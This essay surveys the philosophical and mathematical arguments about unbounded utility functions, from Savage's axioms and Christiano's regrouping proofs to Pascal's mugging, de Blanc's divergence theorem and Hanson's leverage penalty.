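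Finite wealth and time are therefore a good reason to pay little for a ticket from an ordinary casino, but they don't make the expected value converge. It converges only if the player's credence in large prizes falls fast enough and she gives probability zero to every hypothesis on which the prizes have no limit. Physics may make such hypotheses very improbable, but they aren't contradictory, and she could be wrong about the physics.

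A small positive credence in such gambles also affects choices that have nothing to do with gambling. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than Amsterdam, but thinks there is a tiny chance of a genuine St. Petersburg gamble in either city. Both holidays then have infinite expected utility, so comparing their expected utilities no longer favours Cardiff. If the tiny chance is of a Pasadena gamble instead, neither holiday has an expected utility.

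## Which principles of rational choice unbounded utilities violate

Expected utility can't rank some gambles when utility is unbounded, and several results show that the most natural additional rules for ranking them contradict unbounded utility. Each result assumes that certain gambles are available and that preferences over them obey some principle, so a defender of unbounded utility has to reject the principle or exclude the gambles.

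### Savage's axioms imply a bound

Savage's version of expected utility theory is about preferences among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Savage assumed that a rational person can rank all such acts. He did not assume that utility is bounded, but Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts that Savage and Peter Fishburn later discovered that the axioms imply that it is.

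Unbounded utilities violate the seventh axiom, P7, which extends the theory from acts with finitely many outcomes to all acts. Roughly, if one act is at least as good as every possible outcome of a second act, it is at least as good as the second act. The same holds for "at most as good".

Suppose utility has no upper limit. Then some act S is a St. Petersburg gamble, which is better than any sure prize. Let S⁺ be the same act with its smallest prize raised from 2 to 4. This improves the result half the time and otherwise changes nothing, so Savage's other axioms imply that S⁺ is better than S. But S is better than every prize S⁺ can pay, so P7 implies that S is at least as good as S⁺. This is a contradiction, so utility must have an upper limit. A similar argument with losses gives a lower limit.

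P7 is convincing for ordinary acts, whose value lies between that of their best and worst outcomes. It is less convincing here because S⁺ is itself better than every one of its prizes, so the fact that S is also better than all of them is a poor reason to rank S at least as high as S⁺. Someone could therefore drop P7 and keep unbounded utility, but the remaining axioms don't guarantee that expected utility ranks gambles with infinitely many outcomes, even when their expected utilities are finite.

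Wakker instead blames the requirement to rank every act. Once utility is unbounded, this forces a person to rank St. Petersburg gambles, and Wakker knows of no sensible complete ranking of them. Wakker keeps Savage's other postulates, with some adjustments, but applies them to a set of acts that need not include every possible one. Two further conditions limit this set and the preferences over it:

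- Every act is exactly as good as some act with finitely many outcomes. This excludes the St. Petersburg gamble, which is better than all of them.
- If an act is better than some act with finitely many outcomes, it remains better when its best outcomes are capped at a high enough level. The mirror image holds for its worst outcomes. Wakker calls this truncation-continuity.

A gamble that pays utility n with probability 1/2ⁿ shows what the second condition adds. Its expected utility is 2, but someone who valued it at 3 would prefer it to a sure 2.5. Every capped version is worth less than 2, so no cap preserves that preference. Together, the conditions imply that expected utility is finite for every act in the set and ranks them all correctly. Utility can still be unbounded, and even normally distributed.

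Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) had found a similar solution for gambles with given probabilities. Its axioms apply to a set of gambles that contains every mixture of any two of its members. They hold exactly when some utility function ranks the gambles by expected utility and gives each a finite value. The set can include gambles with infinitely many outcomes without forcing utility to be bounded. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* also avoids Savage's bound by not requiring a complete ranking, but Wakker notes that it leaves open how to treat utility that is unbounded both above and below.

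The Savage–Fishburn result therefore shows that no one with unbounded utility can rank every conceivable act by Savage's rules, but not that a rational person has to rank them all.

### Regrouping an infinite gamble

The computer scientist Paul Christiano proved a related result that assumes neither a utility function nor a complete ranking. Let A₀ be some baseline outcome, and let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on each be more than twice as good as the one before, relative to A₀. This means that A₁ is worse than a coin flip between A₀ and A₂, that A₂ is worse than a coin flip between A₀ and A₃, and so on. (A₀ is also worse than a coin flip between A₀ and A₁.) Utilities of 0, 1, 3, 9 and 27 would fit. Now consider the gamble

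G = ½A₀ + ¼A₁ + ⅛A₂ + 1/16 A₃ + …

where the fractions are probabilities. We can divide the half chance of A₀ into chances of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and pair each with one of the other outcomes:

G = ½(½A₀ + ½A₁) + ¼(½A₀ + ½A₂) + ⅛(½A₀ + ½A₃) + …

Each term in the second line is better than the matching term in the first. The first line has a half chance of A₀, where the second has a half chance of a coin flip between A₀ and A₁. The first has a quarter chance of A₁, where the second has a quarter chance of a coin flip between A₀ and A₂. The same pattern holds for every later term. If replacing every part of a mixture with something better improves the mixture, then G is better than itself.

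The regrouping step in the proof only rearranges probabilities, which are positive and sum to one, so their order and grouping make no difference. Rearranging an infinite sum of utilities could change its total, but the proof never adds up utilities.

The premise about mixtures is the questionable one. It follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for mixtures of finitely many parts, but it is a further assumption for mixtures of infinitely many. One can reject it by treating all infinitely valuable gambles as equally good. *Utility need not be bounded* does this with a revised version of Savage's axioms, which defines acts with infinitely many outcomes as limits of simpler ones. The drawback is that a guaranteed improvement can add no value. For example, the St. Petersburg gamble and a "Petrograd" gamble that always pays one unit more both have infinite utility, so neither is preferable.

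This reply doesn't help if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Let B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on have utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, and let

H = ½B₁ + ¼B₂ + ⅛B₃ + 1/16 B₄ + …

We can pair the outcomes in two ways:

H = ¾(⅔B₁ + ⅓B₂) + 3/16(⅔B₃ + ⅓B₄) + …

H = ½B₁ + ⅜(⅔B₂ + ⅓B₃) + 3/32(⅔B₄ + ⅓B₅) + …

In the first grouping, the brackets have expected utilities of −1/3, −3, −27 and so on, so every part is worse than an outcome with utility 0. In the second, B₁ has utility 1 and the brackets have expected utilities of 1, 9 and so on, so every part is better than that outcome. Suppose a mixture of gambles that are all worse than some outcome is itself worse than that outcome, and likewise for better. Then H is both worse and better than the outcome with utility 0.

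Requiring only "at least as good" and "at most as good" does not avoid the contradiction. With utilities of 1, −2, 7, −14, 31 and so on, every part of the first grouping is worth exactly 0 and every part of the second exactly 1, so H would be no better than an outcome of utility 0 and no worse than one of utility 1.

Christiano's last version replaces these dominance principles with one about indifference: if gambles are all exactly as good as some outcome, any mixture of them is too. If the utilities are 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, every bracket in either grouping is worth exactly 0. The first grouping therefore makes H exactly as good as 0. But in the second, H is a half chance of B₁, which is better than 0, and a half chance of something exactly as good as 0, so H is better than 0.

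If outcomes can be arbitrarily good but not arbitrarily bad, or the reverse, H doesn't exist, but a gamble like G still does. Adding infinite numbers to the utility scale doesn't help either, because the proofs use only the order of preference. The remaining options are to reject the principles about mixtures, exclude gambles such as G and H, or accept a bound on utility. Christiano thinks accepting a bound is easiest, but grants that people can't simply choose what to value. For someone committed to unbounded utility, Christiano suggests no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty. That seems premature, since the proofs don't show that preferences must cover gambles such as G and H.

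### A swap that loses fifty dollars

Russell and Isaacs defend a principle about infinite mixtures by describing what happens to someone who violates it. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a St. Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger in Long Beach offers her $100 to swap it for ticket B, which has the same rules but depends on a different coin. The round trip by taxi costs $50, so Lin expects to come home with an equivalent ticket and an extra $50. When she arrives, she learns that B's coin has already been tossed and first landed heads on the fourth toss, so B pays only $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, including the $116 she would get by swapping, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

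Lin would have done the same whatever B's coin had shown, because every possible prize is finite. She could have known this before leaving. By following her preferences at each step she ends up with ticket A minus $50, which is certain to be worse than staying at home with ticket A. (If Lin doesn't prefer B plus $50 to A, then she prefers A plus $50 to B, and the story works with the tickets reversed.)

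Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any finite or infinite list of events, each with positive probability, exactly one of which will happen. If one option is at least as good as another given each event, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better given some event, it is better overall. Lin prefers ticket A given any result for B, and ticket B given any result for A, so the principle would make each ticket better than the other.

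Christiano describes an even stranger consequence, that a one-in-a-million chance of a ticket would be at least as good as a ticket. Whatever prize Lin sees her own ticket win, she would trade it for a one-in-a-million chance of a fresh ticket, since that chance still has infinite expected utility. If she would swap after every result, then by the principle she should swap before seeing any.

Savage's sure-thing principle is essentially the finite version of Russell and Isaacs's principle. They argue that the usual reasons for the finite version apply equally to the infinite one. People who violate either version can choose a plan that is sure to do worse than another, pay to avoid free information, or reject good advice. Suppose a friend who shares Lin's values knows how B turned out and may tell her only whether to swap. Whatever the result, the friend will say no, but Lin, who doesn't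 know the result, still wants to swap. Questions with infinitely many possible answers are also ordinary. For example, no finite list covers everything someone might see when she looks out of a window.

Lin could try to protect herself by predicting her change of mind and staying at home. Russell and Isaacs therefore change the story so that prediction hurts her. The stranger is coming to her, and will reveal A's result before offering B in exchange for A and $100. Lin predicts that she will accept the offer, whatever A's result. She currently considers B minus $100 worse than A minus $50, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. Yet she could have met the stranger, refused the swap and kept both ticket A and the $50.

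Lin could also make a plan and stick to it even when it starts to look bad. Russell and Isaacs reply that decision theory would then guide only one special choice, the choice of a plan. A more radical defence is that rationality applies only to choices at a single time, so Lin's present and later selves are like two players who each act sensibly but do badly together. Russell and Isaacs answer that this defence would equally undermine the argument for Savage's finite principle. Their answer is strong only against people who accept Savage's principle because of that argument.

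Their principle rules out any infinite sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to a fixed baseline. If preferences have real-valued utilities, those utilities must therefore be bounded, but some preferences have no real-valued utilities. Russell and Isaacs imagine Maggie, who can go to an aquarium, go to a park or stay at home. She prefers whichever option gives the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only to break ties. The aquarium is infinitely better than the park for her, yet she satisfies the principle, so it permits some infinite values.

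### Infinitely many favourable bets

The philosopher Vann McGee argued for bounded utility with a series of bets that are each favourable but together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, present a version in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. Each bet after the first loses if the first tails comes one toss too early for that bet to win.

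| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if on toss 1 | $9 if on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if on toss 2 | $21 if on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if on toss 3 | $45 if on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

Each later bet is half as likely to win as to lose, but a win pays slightly more than twice what a loss costs. The expected gains add up to $2, but someone who accepts every bet always loses exactly $1. If the first tails comes on toss 3, for example, she wins $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4.

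If she accepts only the first ten bets, she instead loses $1 with probability 511/512 and wins $3,069 with probability 1/1,024, for an expected gain of just under $2. As the number of bets grows, the chance of winning shrinks and the prize grows, which keeps the expected gain near $2, but if she accepts all the bets, there is no outcome in which she wins.

McGee's conclusion assumes that someone who finds each bet favourable must also find the whole package favourable. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this for infinite packages, with an example that doesn't involve chance. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. Eve wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as she can. Whatever else she takes, she is better off taking any given piece than refusing it, yet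 she should obviously not take them all.

If Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once, she should compare complete selections. There is no best one, since she can always improve on a finite selection by adding a piece, but a large finite selection is better than everything. The same applies to McGee's bets. (Some selections can't be compared by expected gain at all. The odd-numbered bets together have no expected value.)

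If the choices come one at a time and she can commit herself in advance, she should commit to accepting a finite number of offers. If she can't, and she is sure that her present choice won't influence later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she should accept each offer and will be ruined. They think she is ruined because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. People who think that rationality must also govern a whole series of choices will find this hard to accept.

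They also show that bounding utility doesn't remove the underlying oddity. One can divide each bet into smaller ones, each risking $1 to win more than $2, and offer every small bet to a different person. Each person then makes a favourable bet, even if their utility is bounded, and the person offering the bets is still sure to profit. McGee's series therefore shows that infinitely many favourable bets need not add up to a favourable package, and it is weak evidence against unbounded utility.

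Russell and Isaacs argue that the same answer doesn't work for Lin. Eve can't be blamed for choosing a selection that another selection beats, because every selection has that defect. But Lin could have stayed at home, and no other plan was sure to beat that. She also faced only two decisions, so the failure of infinite packages can't explain her loss. Arntzenius and colleagues could still say that Lin was rational but unable to bind herself, though that defence also threatens the finite principle.

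### Same probabilities, different values

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory assumes that two gambles are equally good if they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. De Finetti's standard of coherence requires that no finite set of trades based on a person's valuations guarantee her a loss. In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show that the assumption conflicts with this standard when expected utility is infinite.

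Three tickets show the conflict. Ticket Z is a St. Petersburg ticket that pays in units of utility. The payoffs of tickets X and Y depend on Z and on one additional coin toss. If the coin lands heads, X pays twice what Z pays and Y pays 2. If it lands tails, X pays 2 and Y pays twice what Z pays.

| Additional coin | X pays | Y pays | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2Z | 2 | 2Z + 2 |
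| Tails | 2 | 2Z | 2Z + 2 |

X pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, because doubling a prize requires another coin toss, which halves its probability. X therefore pays each prize with the same probability as Z, and so does Y. But X and Y together always pay 2 more than twice what Z pays. Someone willing to swap X for the payoff of Z, and then Y for the same payoff again, is certain to lose 2 units. To avoid this, she has to value X or Y more than Z.

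This can't happen when expected utility is finite. If Z had a finite expected utility m, X and Y would each have expected utility m + 1, so their probabilities would have to differ from Z's. The St. Petersburg ticket has infinite expected utility, so adding one doesn't change it.

This result is harder to dismiss than McGee's because it needs only two swaps. Its premise that swaps acceptable separately must be acceptable together can be questioned. Someone could be indifferent between X and Z when she owns only one of them, but refuse to exchange X for Z when she also owns Y. That would protect her from the loss, but she would have to assess all her tickets together before deciding on any one of them, and could no longer value the collection by adding up the value of each ticket.

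Another response is to accept the result and drop the idea that probabilities alone determine a gamble's value. Preferences would then apply to acts, which specify what happens in each state, and X could be better than Z despite having the same probabilities. Russell and Isaacs also mention that Meacham uses the same argument against the assumption that any two options are comparable. The proof does not determine which of these responses is correct.

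### Is it enough for utility to be integrable?

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposes a single answer to most of these arguments. He attributes the trouble to utility that isn't integrable under the probabilities in question, rather than to unbounded utility itself. S, G, H and the tickets all have infinite expected absolute utility. If extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are unlikely enough, none of these gambles arises.

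The proposal is consistent. If a given unbounded utility function is integrable under each of finitely many gambles, it is also integrable under any mixture of them. It remains integrable after learning that an event of probability p has happened, because the expected absolute utility can grow by a factor of at most 1/p. Within the set of all gambles under which the function is integrable, expected utility even satisfies the Countable Sure Thing Principle, because the sums converge absolutely and regrouping their terms doesn't change the totals. Fishburn's 1975 axioms allow exactly this kind of set.

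The set lacks some infinite mixtures. It contains sure prizes of utility 2, 4, 8 and so on, but not the St. Petersburg gamble, which mixes them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Nate Soares, another researcher who responded to Christiano's proofs, identified their hidden assumption as the claim that mixing infinitely many gambles always produces another gamble one must be able to rank. Christiano replied that the proofs openly assume something stronger, that one has preferences over every probability distribution, and agreed that one could reject this.

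McGee's bets are a partial exception. Each bet has finitely many results, and the complete package is certain to lose $1, so each bet and the package are integrable. Only some other selections, such as the odd-numbered bets taken together, are not integrable. Someone who relies on integrability therefore still needs Arntzenius and colleagues' answer, or a reason to think that no one could offer her the whole series.

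Christiano's main objection is that the excluded mixtures may arise in real decisions. A person's uncertainty about the world is already a mixture of infinitely many possibilities, since she could never finish listing the ways the universe might be. Some contain vastly more happy people than others, and Christiano thinks a realistic distribution over them gives the number of happy people an infinite expected value, like the prize in the St. Petersburg gamble. If so, someone who values happy people without limit can't dismiss such gambles as irrelevant, because she faces one whatever she does.

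Allowing only gambles with finitely many outcomes leads to a similar difficulty, because a decision can have infinitely many possible outcomes even if each later decision it might lead to has only finitely many. Christiano gives the example of parents deciding how to raise a child. If the child might later face any of infinitely many decisions, the parents' choice already has infinitely many possible outcomes.

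Soares finds the point about our actual beliefs important but isn't convinced by it. He guesses that sound reasoning might make long St. Petersburg games much less likely than their short descriptions suggest. This depends partly on one's prior, because under some priors that favour simple hypotheses, no computable unbounded utility function is integrable.

*Utility need not be bounded* is stricter and treats games such as Pasadena as outside the scope of utility theory. A critic in the discussion objects that some people give these games positive credence and have preferences about them, so the theory must either deny that these people have utility functions or ignore part of what they believe. The author replies that every set of axioms excludes something, and that Savage's exclude more. This is a fair defence of the axioms, but it offers no guidance to people with those beliefs.

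Integrability therefore rescues unbounded utility only for people whose beliefs make their expected utility finite. Learning that an event has happened can't make it infinite if they already gave that event positive probability. But taking a new hypothesis seriously can make it infinite, because even a tiny credence in a genuine St. Petersburg offer is enough. If utility is bounded, expected utility is finite whatever a person comes to believe.

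## Pascal's mugging and the growth of utility against probability

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a small payment and promises or threatens something enormous, without offering proof. He is almost certainly lying, but the stakes can be so high that paying has the higher expected utility even if the chance that he is honest is tiny. The thought experiment illustrates a problem with a standard way of assigning probabilities, which makes extreme outcomes too likely for unbounded utility to be integrable.

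### Two muggers

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem. In his version, from *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In the arrow notation, one arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3³), which is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. With three arrows, the number is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. Four arrows give a far larger number.

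In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) uses smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to bargain for Blaise Pascal's wallet. Pascal values each happy day equally and without limit, and the wallet is worth one happy day to him. When the mugger offers to bring back 2,000 times the money, Pascal doubts that the mugger has that much. The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have magic that can grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger can and will keep any such promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸. Pascal hands over his wallet because he expects to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one.

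Pascal could have refused to name a probability before hearing the promise. The philosopher Peter Baumann suggests that the probability should fall as the promise grows, which is how Pascal reasoned about the money. But *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any amount. If so, the probability Pascal assigns should depend mainly on how likely the magic is to exist.

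Pascal could also allow for mistakes in his own estimates, as a friend advises in Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022). Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can only guess which kind he has met. The average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger promises just enough that Pascal, going by his guess, expects 1.5 days in return for his wallet. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the promise is worth about 0.75 days at the average chance, and he should refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the promise is worth about 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore plan to pay only the muggers who seem less honest. Allowing for error changes how much a mugger has to promise, but a large enough promise still gives Pascal reason to pay.

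A well-known reply to Pascal's Wager is that there are many possible gods, including one who rewards only atheists, and if all their rewards are infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel out. This reply doesn't carry over directly to the mugging. The mugger assures Pascal that his powers are "strictly finite", so the possible rewards can differ in size and probability, and a tiny difference can decide what Pascal should do.

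The mugging also differs from the St. Petersburg gamble because a single finite promise has a finite expected utility, so Pascal's decision follows from the ordinary formula. The expected utility diverges only when we add up every promise that someone might make or keep, including those that nobody has mentioned.

### Short descriptions of very large numbers

One influential way to assign a probability to each promise is to use a simplicity prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It treats hypotheses as computer programs and gives a program of n bits an initial probability of about 1/2ⁿ. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at about one in a million.

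*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) shows how easily a promise can outgrow this seemingly strict penalty. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. Since 2³³² is about 10¹⁰⁰, the expected number of lives saved is below one if the hypothesis that he is honest takes more than about 332 bits. It probably does, because the program has to specify the laws of a higher universe and the stranger's mind. But if he offers to save a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) lives, the hypothesis would need about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits to keep the expected number below one, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

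Suppose the story takes 1,000 bits and the number of lives adds 50 more.

| Lives promised | Bits needed to bring the expected number down to one | Expected lives with 1,050 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 60 | 10⁻²⁹⁸ |
| Googol | 332 | 10⁻²¹⁶ |
| 3↑↑4 | 12 trillion | About 10^(3.6 trillion) |
| Googolplex | 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ | 10^(10¹⁰⁰ − 316) |

The first row uses the number from Bostrom's promise. Yudkowsky thinks it is too small to show the problem, since one can reasonably give a random stranger less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of having the powers to keep such a promise. To outweigh the low probability assigned by the simplicity prior, the number must be built by at least two exponentiations.

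Making the story more complicated doesn't help much. If describing it took a million bits instead of 1,000, the exponent in the last row would fall by about 300,000, which is negligible next to a googol. A stricter formula than 1/2ⁿ doesn't help either, because the stranger can add another arrow with only a few more bits. The largest number that an n-bit program can print outgrows every computable function of n (one that some program can calculate for all inputs).

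### De Blanc's theorem

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, turned this fact into a theorem. An unknown function represents the environment. The person chooses an input, which stands for an action, and receives an output, which stands for an outcome. She has already tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. The theorem assumes that:

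- Her hypotheses include every computable function that fits her observations.
- Her prior has a positive, computable lower bound. Given any program for one of these functions, one can calculate a positive number that the function's probability is sure to equal or exceed.
- The absolute value of her utility is always at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

The sum for the expected utility of the new input therefore doesn't converge. Neither the prior nor the utility function has to be computable. A computable utility function meets the third condition whenever it is unbounded, so its expected utilities converge exactly when it is bounded.

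The proof begins by numbering all programs. Let B(j) be the largest output that any program numbered up to j gives for the new input, ignoring programs that never finish. For any computable function f, B(j) exceeds f(j) infinitely often. If it didn't, adding a constant to f would give a computable function F that is always larger than B. But by the recursion theorem, a program can use its own number, so some program p outputs F(p). Then B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts F being always larger than B.

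We can then turn each program into a hypothesis about the environment. For the inputs already tried, the hypothesis returns the outputs that the person observed. For the new input, it runs the program and searches for an outcome whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. The search succeeds because the lower bound on utility is computable and unbounded. The program that produced B(j) therefore gives a hypothesis on which the new input has a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value.

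Because the prior has a computable lower bound, there is a computable function q such that each hypothesis built from the first j programs has a probability of at least 1/q(j). B(j) exceeds q(j) infinitely often, and each time it does, probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value. The sum for expected utility therefore has infinitely many terms of this size, so it can't converge.

De Blanc (2009, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*) extends the result to someone who acts and observes repeatedly, with utility depending on the whole sequence of observations. If her utility is computable and unbounded above, the expected utility of every policy is plus infinity or undefined. If her utility is also unbounded below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

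These proofs don't depend on a mugger, since walking past the stranger leads to the same kind of divergent sum as paying him. More evidence doesn't prevent the divergence, because the hypotheses that cause it fit whatever finite set of observations the person has made. A prior that penalizes complex hypotheses more heavily doesn't prevent it either, as long as the prior has a computable lower bound. De Blanc's example gives program number i a weight of 1/2ⁱ. Writing down i takes only about log₂ i bits, so the weight shrinks doubly exponentially with the length of the description, and the sums still diverge.

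De Blanc lists several possible ways to avoid the divergence: bounding utility, considering fewer hypotheses, or letting utility depend on something other than the person's own observations. The theorem no longer applies in the last case, but the sums may still diverge.

Utility could also be uncomputable. De Blanc's example is a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of what the person observes, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility has no upper limit, but de Blanc concludes that its expected value is finite because a short program can't produce anything very complex. That is correct for the prior with weights of 1/2ⁱ, but not for the standard simplicity prior. For each n, there are 2ⁿ sequences that start with a string of n bits and continue with zeros. A program can specify one of them by stating n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits, and then listing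 the string. Together, the sequences therefore have a probability of at least a constant times 1/n². Most of them have a complexity of about n, so they contribute at least a constant times 1/n to expected utility. Expected utility is therefore infinite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

Even when the sums converge, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example in which a person should press a button at some point but always does better by waiting one more step. The paper ensures that a best policy exists by requiring utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future have little effect on it.

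### Penalizing influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested penalizing a hypothesis according to how much influence it implies one has. If one person controls the fate of N people, a randomly chosen person among them has a chance of roughly 1/N of being the one in control. Someone who hears that 3↑↑↑3 lives depend on her five dollars should therefore start with a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3 that this is true.

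This penalty isn't enough by itself. If saving N lives has probability 1/N, every promise is worth one expected life. Yudkowsky points out that the person could bargain to pay a penny for a promise 500 times smaller and still expect to save one life. The expected values of infinitely many such promises also add up to infinity, as in the St. Petersburg gamble.

Yudkowsky therefore combines the penalty with the simplicity prior. An n-bit hypothesis on which N lives depend on the person then contributes about

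(1/2ⁿ) × (1/N) × N = 1/2ⁿ

and the sum over all hypotheses is finite. The combined prior escapes de Blanc's theorem because it has no computable lower bound. To find out how small a probability should be, one has to run the hypothesis and see how many people it contains, and there is no general way to tell in advance whether the program will finish.

The repair makes the effects of a person's own choices integrable if utility is proportional to the number of people she affects. In Bostrom's story, all the happy days promised to Pascal are his own, so counting people wouldn't penalize the promise. Yudkowsky also describes a version that counts points in a network of causes and effects, which might cover this case.

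Hanson's argument limits the chance that someone controls N lives, but not the chance that N people exist. For someone who values every happy life equally, the expected number of happy people could still be infinite whatever she does, as Christiano described. She would then have to compare her options by their differences, as Nordhaus proposed for asteroids that no policy can stop. Yudkowsky sketches a reality in which this total converges too, because the inhabitants of each universe share a fixed amount of "realness". But a universe with a googolplex happy people then counts for no more than an equally simple one with a single happy person, which comes close to bounding utility.

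The main objection is that the penalty requires absurd amounts of evidence. Suppose the stranger says that a googolplex lives are at stake, then tears open the sky and shows the machine that will save them. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence. Yudkowsky's very generous estimate is that nothing a person could see in a century would be more than 10^(10²⁶) times as likely if the stranger were honest as if he were lying. So the person he approaches must still believe he is lying. She would also have to reject a simple physical theory that fit all the data if it implied that we could have a googolplex descendants, since their existence might depend on us.

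Smaller stakes don't cause this problem. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that all of it depends on the hundred billion people who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those people is around 10⁻⁶⁸, but 226 bits of evidence can overcome that. Looking around a room on Earth provides far more.

Larger stakes also have a partial answer. If a hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the stranger is honest than when the stranger is lying, seeing one raises the probability of honesty from 1/N to a billion/N. Multiplying by N lives gives an expected billion lives saved for five dollars. The person should therefore pay, and her decision depends on the strength of the evidence, not on N. Yudkowsky finds this answer suspicious because the person would be paying while still almost certain that it does no good.

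Yudkowsky would instead conclude that the original prior had been wrong. But someone who expects to take the stranger seriously after seeing a hole in the sky already gives his story some probability, at least her probability of seeing the hole multiplied by her credence in the story afterwards. That number is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as N grows, so a large enough promise makes up for it. Yudkowsky admits that refusing to pay before the evidence appears is then logically incoherent, and defends this as a consequence of limited computing power. That may excuse a person's refusal, but she no longer has the single consistent prior that made the sum converge.

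*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends priors that penalize large effects in proportion to their size. It concedes that choosing beliefs to avoid unwelcome decisions looks like motivated reasoning, but argues that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, has no better justification. A commenter replies that many other assumptions would also let us learn from experience, so usefulness alone is a weak reason to choose one. Hanson's argument is stronger here because it derives the penalty from how few people can have such influence.

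### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue Bostrom's dialogue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* and argue that the mugging is a deeper problem than the St. Petersburg gamble. Richard Jeffrey could dismiss the gamble by calling anyone who offers it a liar. But the mugger doesn't need to show that he has a bank or even a coin, because Pascal's credence already allows for the chance that the mugger is lying. The offer is also always present, since anyone can imagine that the next person she meets is secretly the mugger.

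The contrast seems overstated, because Hájek and Smithson already answer Jeffrey with their point about small credences. But Hiller and Hasan are right that one can't avoid the mugging by refusing to take part. De Blanc's theorem supports them, since it applies to every untried action.

In the dialogue, Pascal assigns lower probabilities to larger promises. He gives a promise of x happy days a 1/(10⁶(x + 1,000)) chance of being kept, so its expected value is always less than a millionth of a day. He also gives the mugger a 1/2ˣ chance of promising x days, which makes the total finite. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that 2ˣ colleagues are silently making the same promise. This cancels the factor of 1/2ˣ, so the terms approach a millionth instead of zero and their sum is infinite. Pascal thinks the story of the colleagues has only a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of being true, but the sum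 is still infinite when divided by 10¹⁸. He could choose a formula that falls faster, but the mugger replies that it would be ad hoc to change it whenever someone thinks of a larger promise.

A stranger then offers Pascal the "many muggers" reply, which is that one of the colleagues might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days precisely because he refused to pay. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his word. For every remote reward for paying, there is an equally likely and equally large reward for refusing, and the mugger's trick is to draw attention only to the rewards for paying. Once Pascal considers both, they cancel and he can keep his wallet. Small probabilities without such a counterpart still count. For example, the mugger might knock him out, and stepping back makes this less likely at every moment.

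Hiller and Hasan treat the mugger's promise as evidence against him, rather than as evidence that breaks the symmetry in his favour, because someone with unlimited powers would hardly need to mug anyone. This lowers the probability that he has the powers, but it doesn't show that the chance that paying saves the lives exactly equals the chance that paying kills them. Yudkowsky argues that the two chances wouldn't be equal, and that with 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the slightest difference would decide the matter. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no reason, from where he stands, to favour either side. Their stranger concedes that if the two totals did differ, perhaps Pascal should accept the offer.

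The reply doesn't make utility integrable. If the remote rewards for paying and refusing each have infinite expected value, Pascal has to cancel matching rewards before adding anything up, and expected utility theory has no rule for doing so. Hiller and Hasan present their solution as consistent with classical decision theory, but it is consistent only when the totals are finite.

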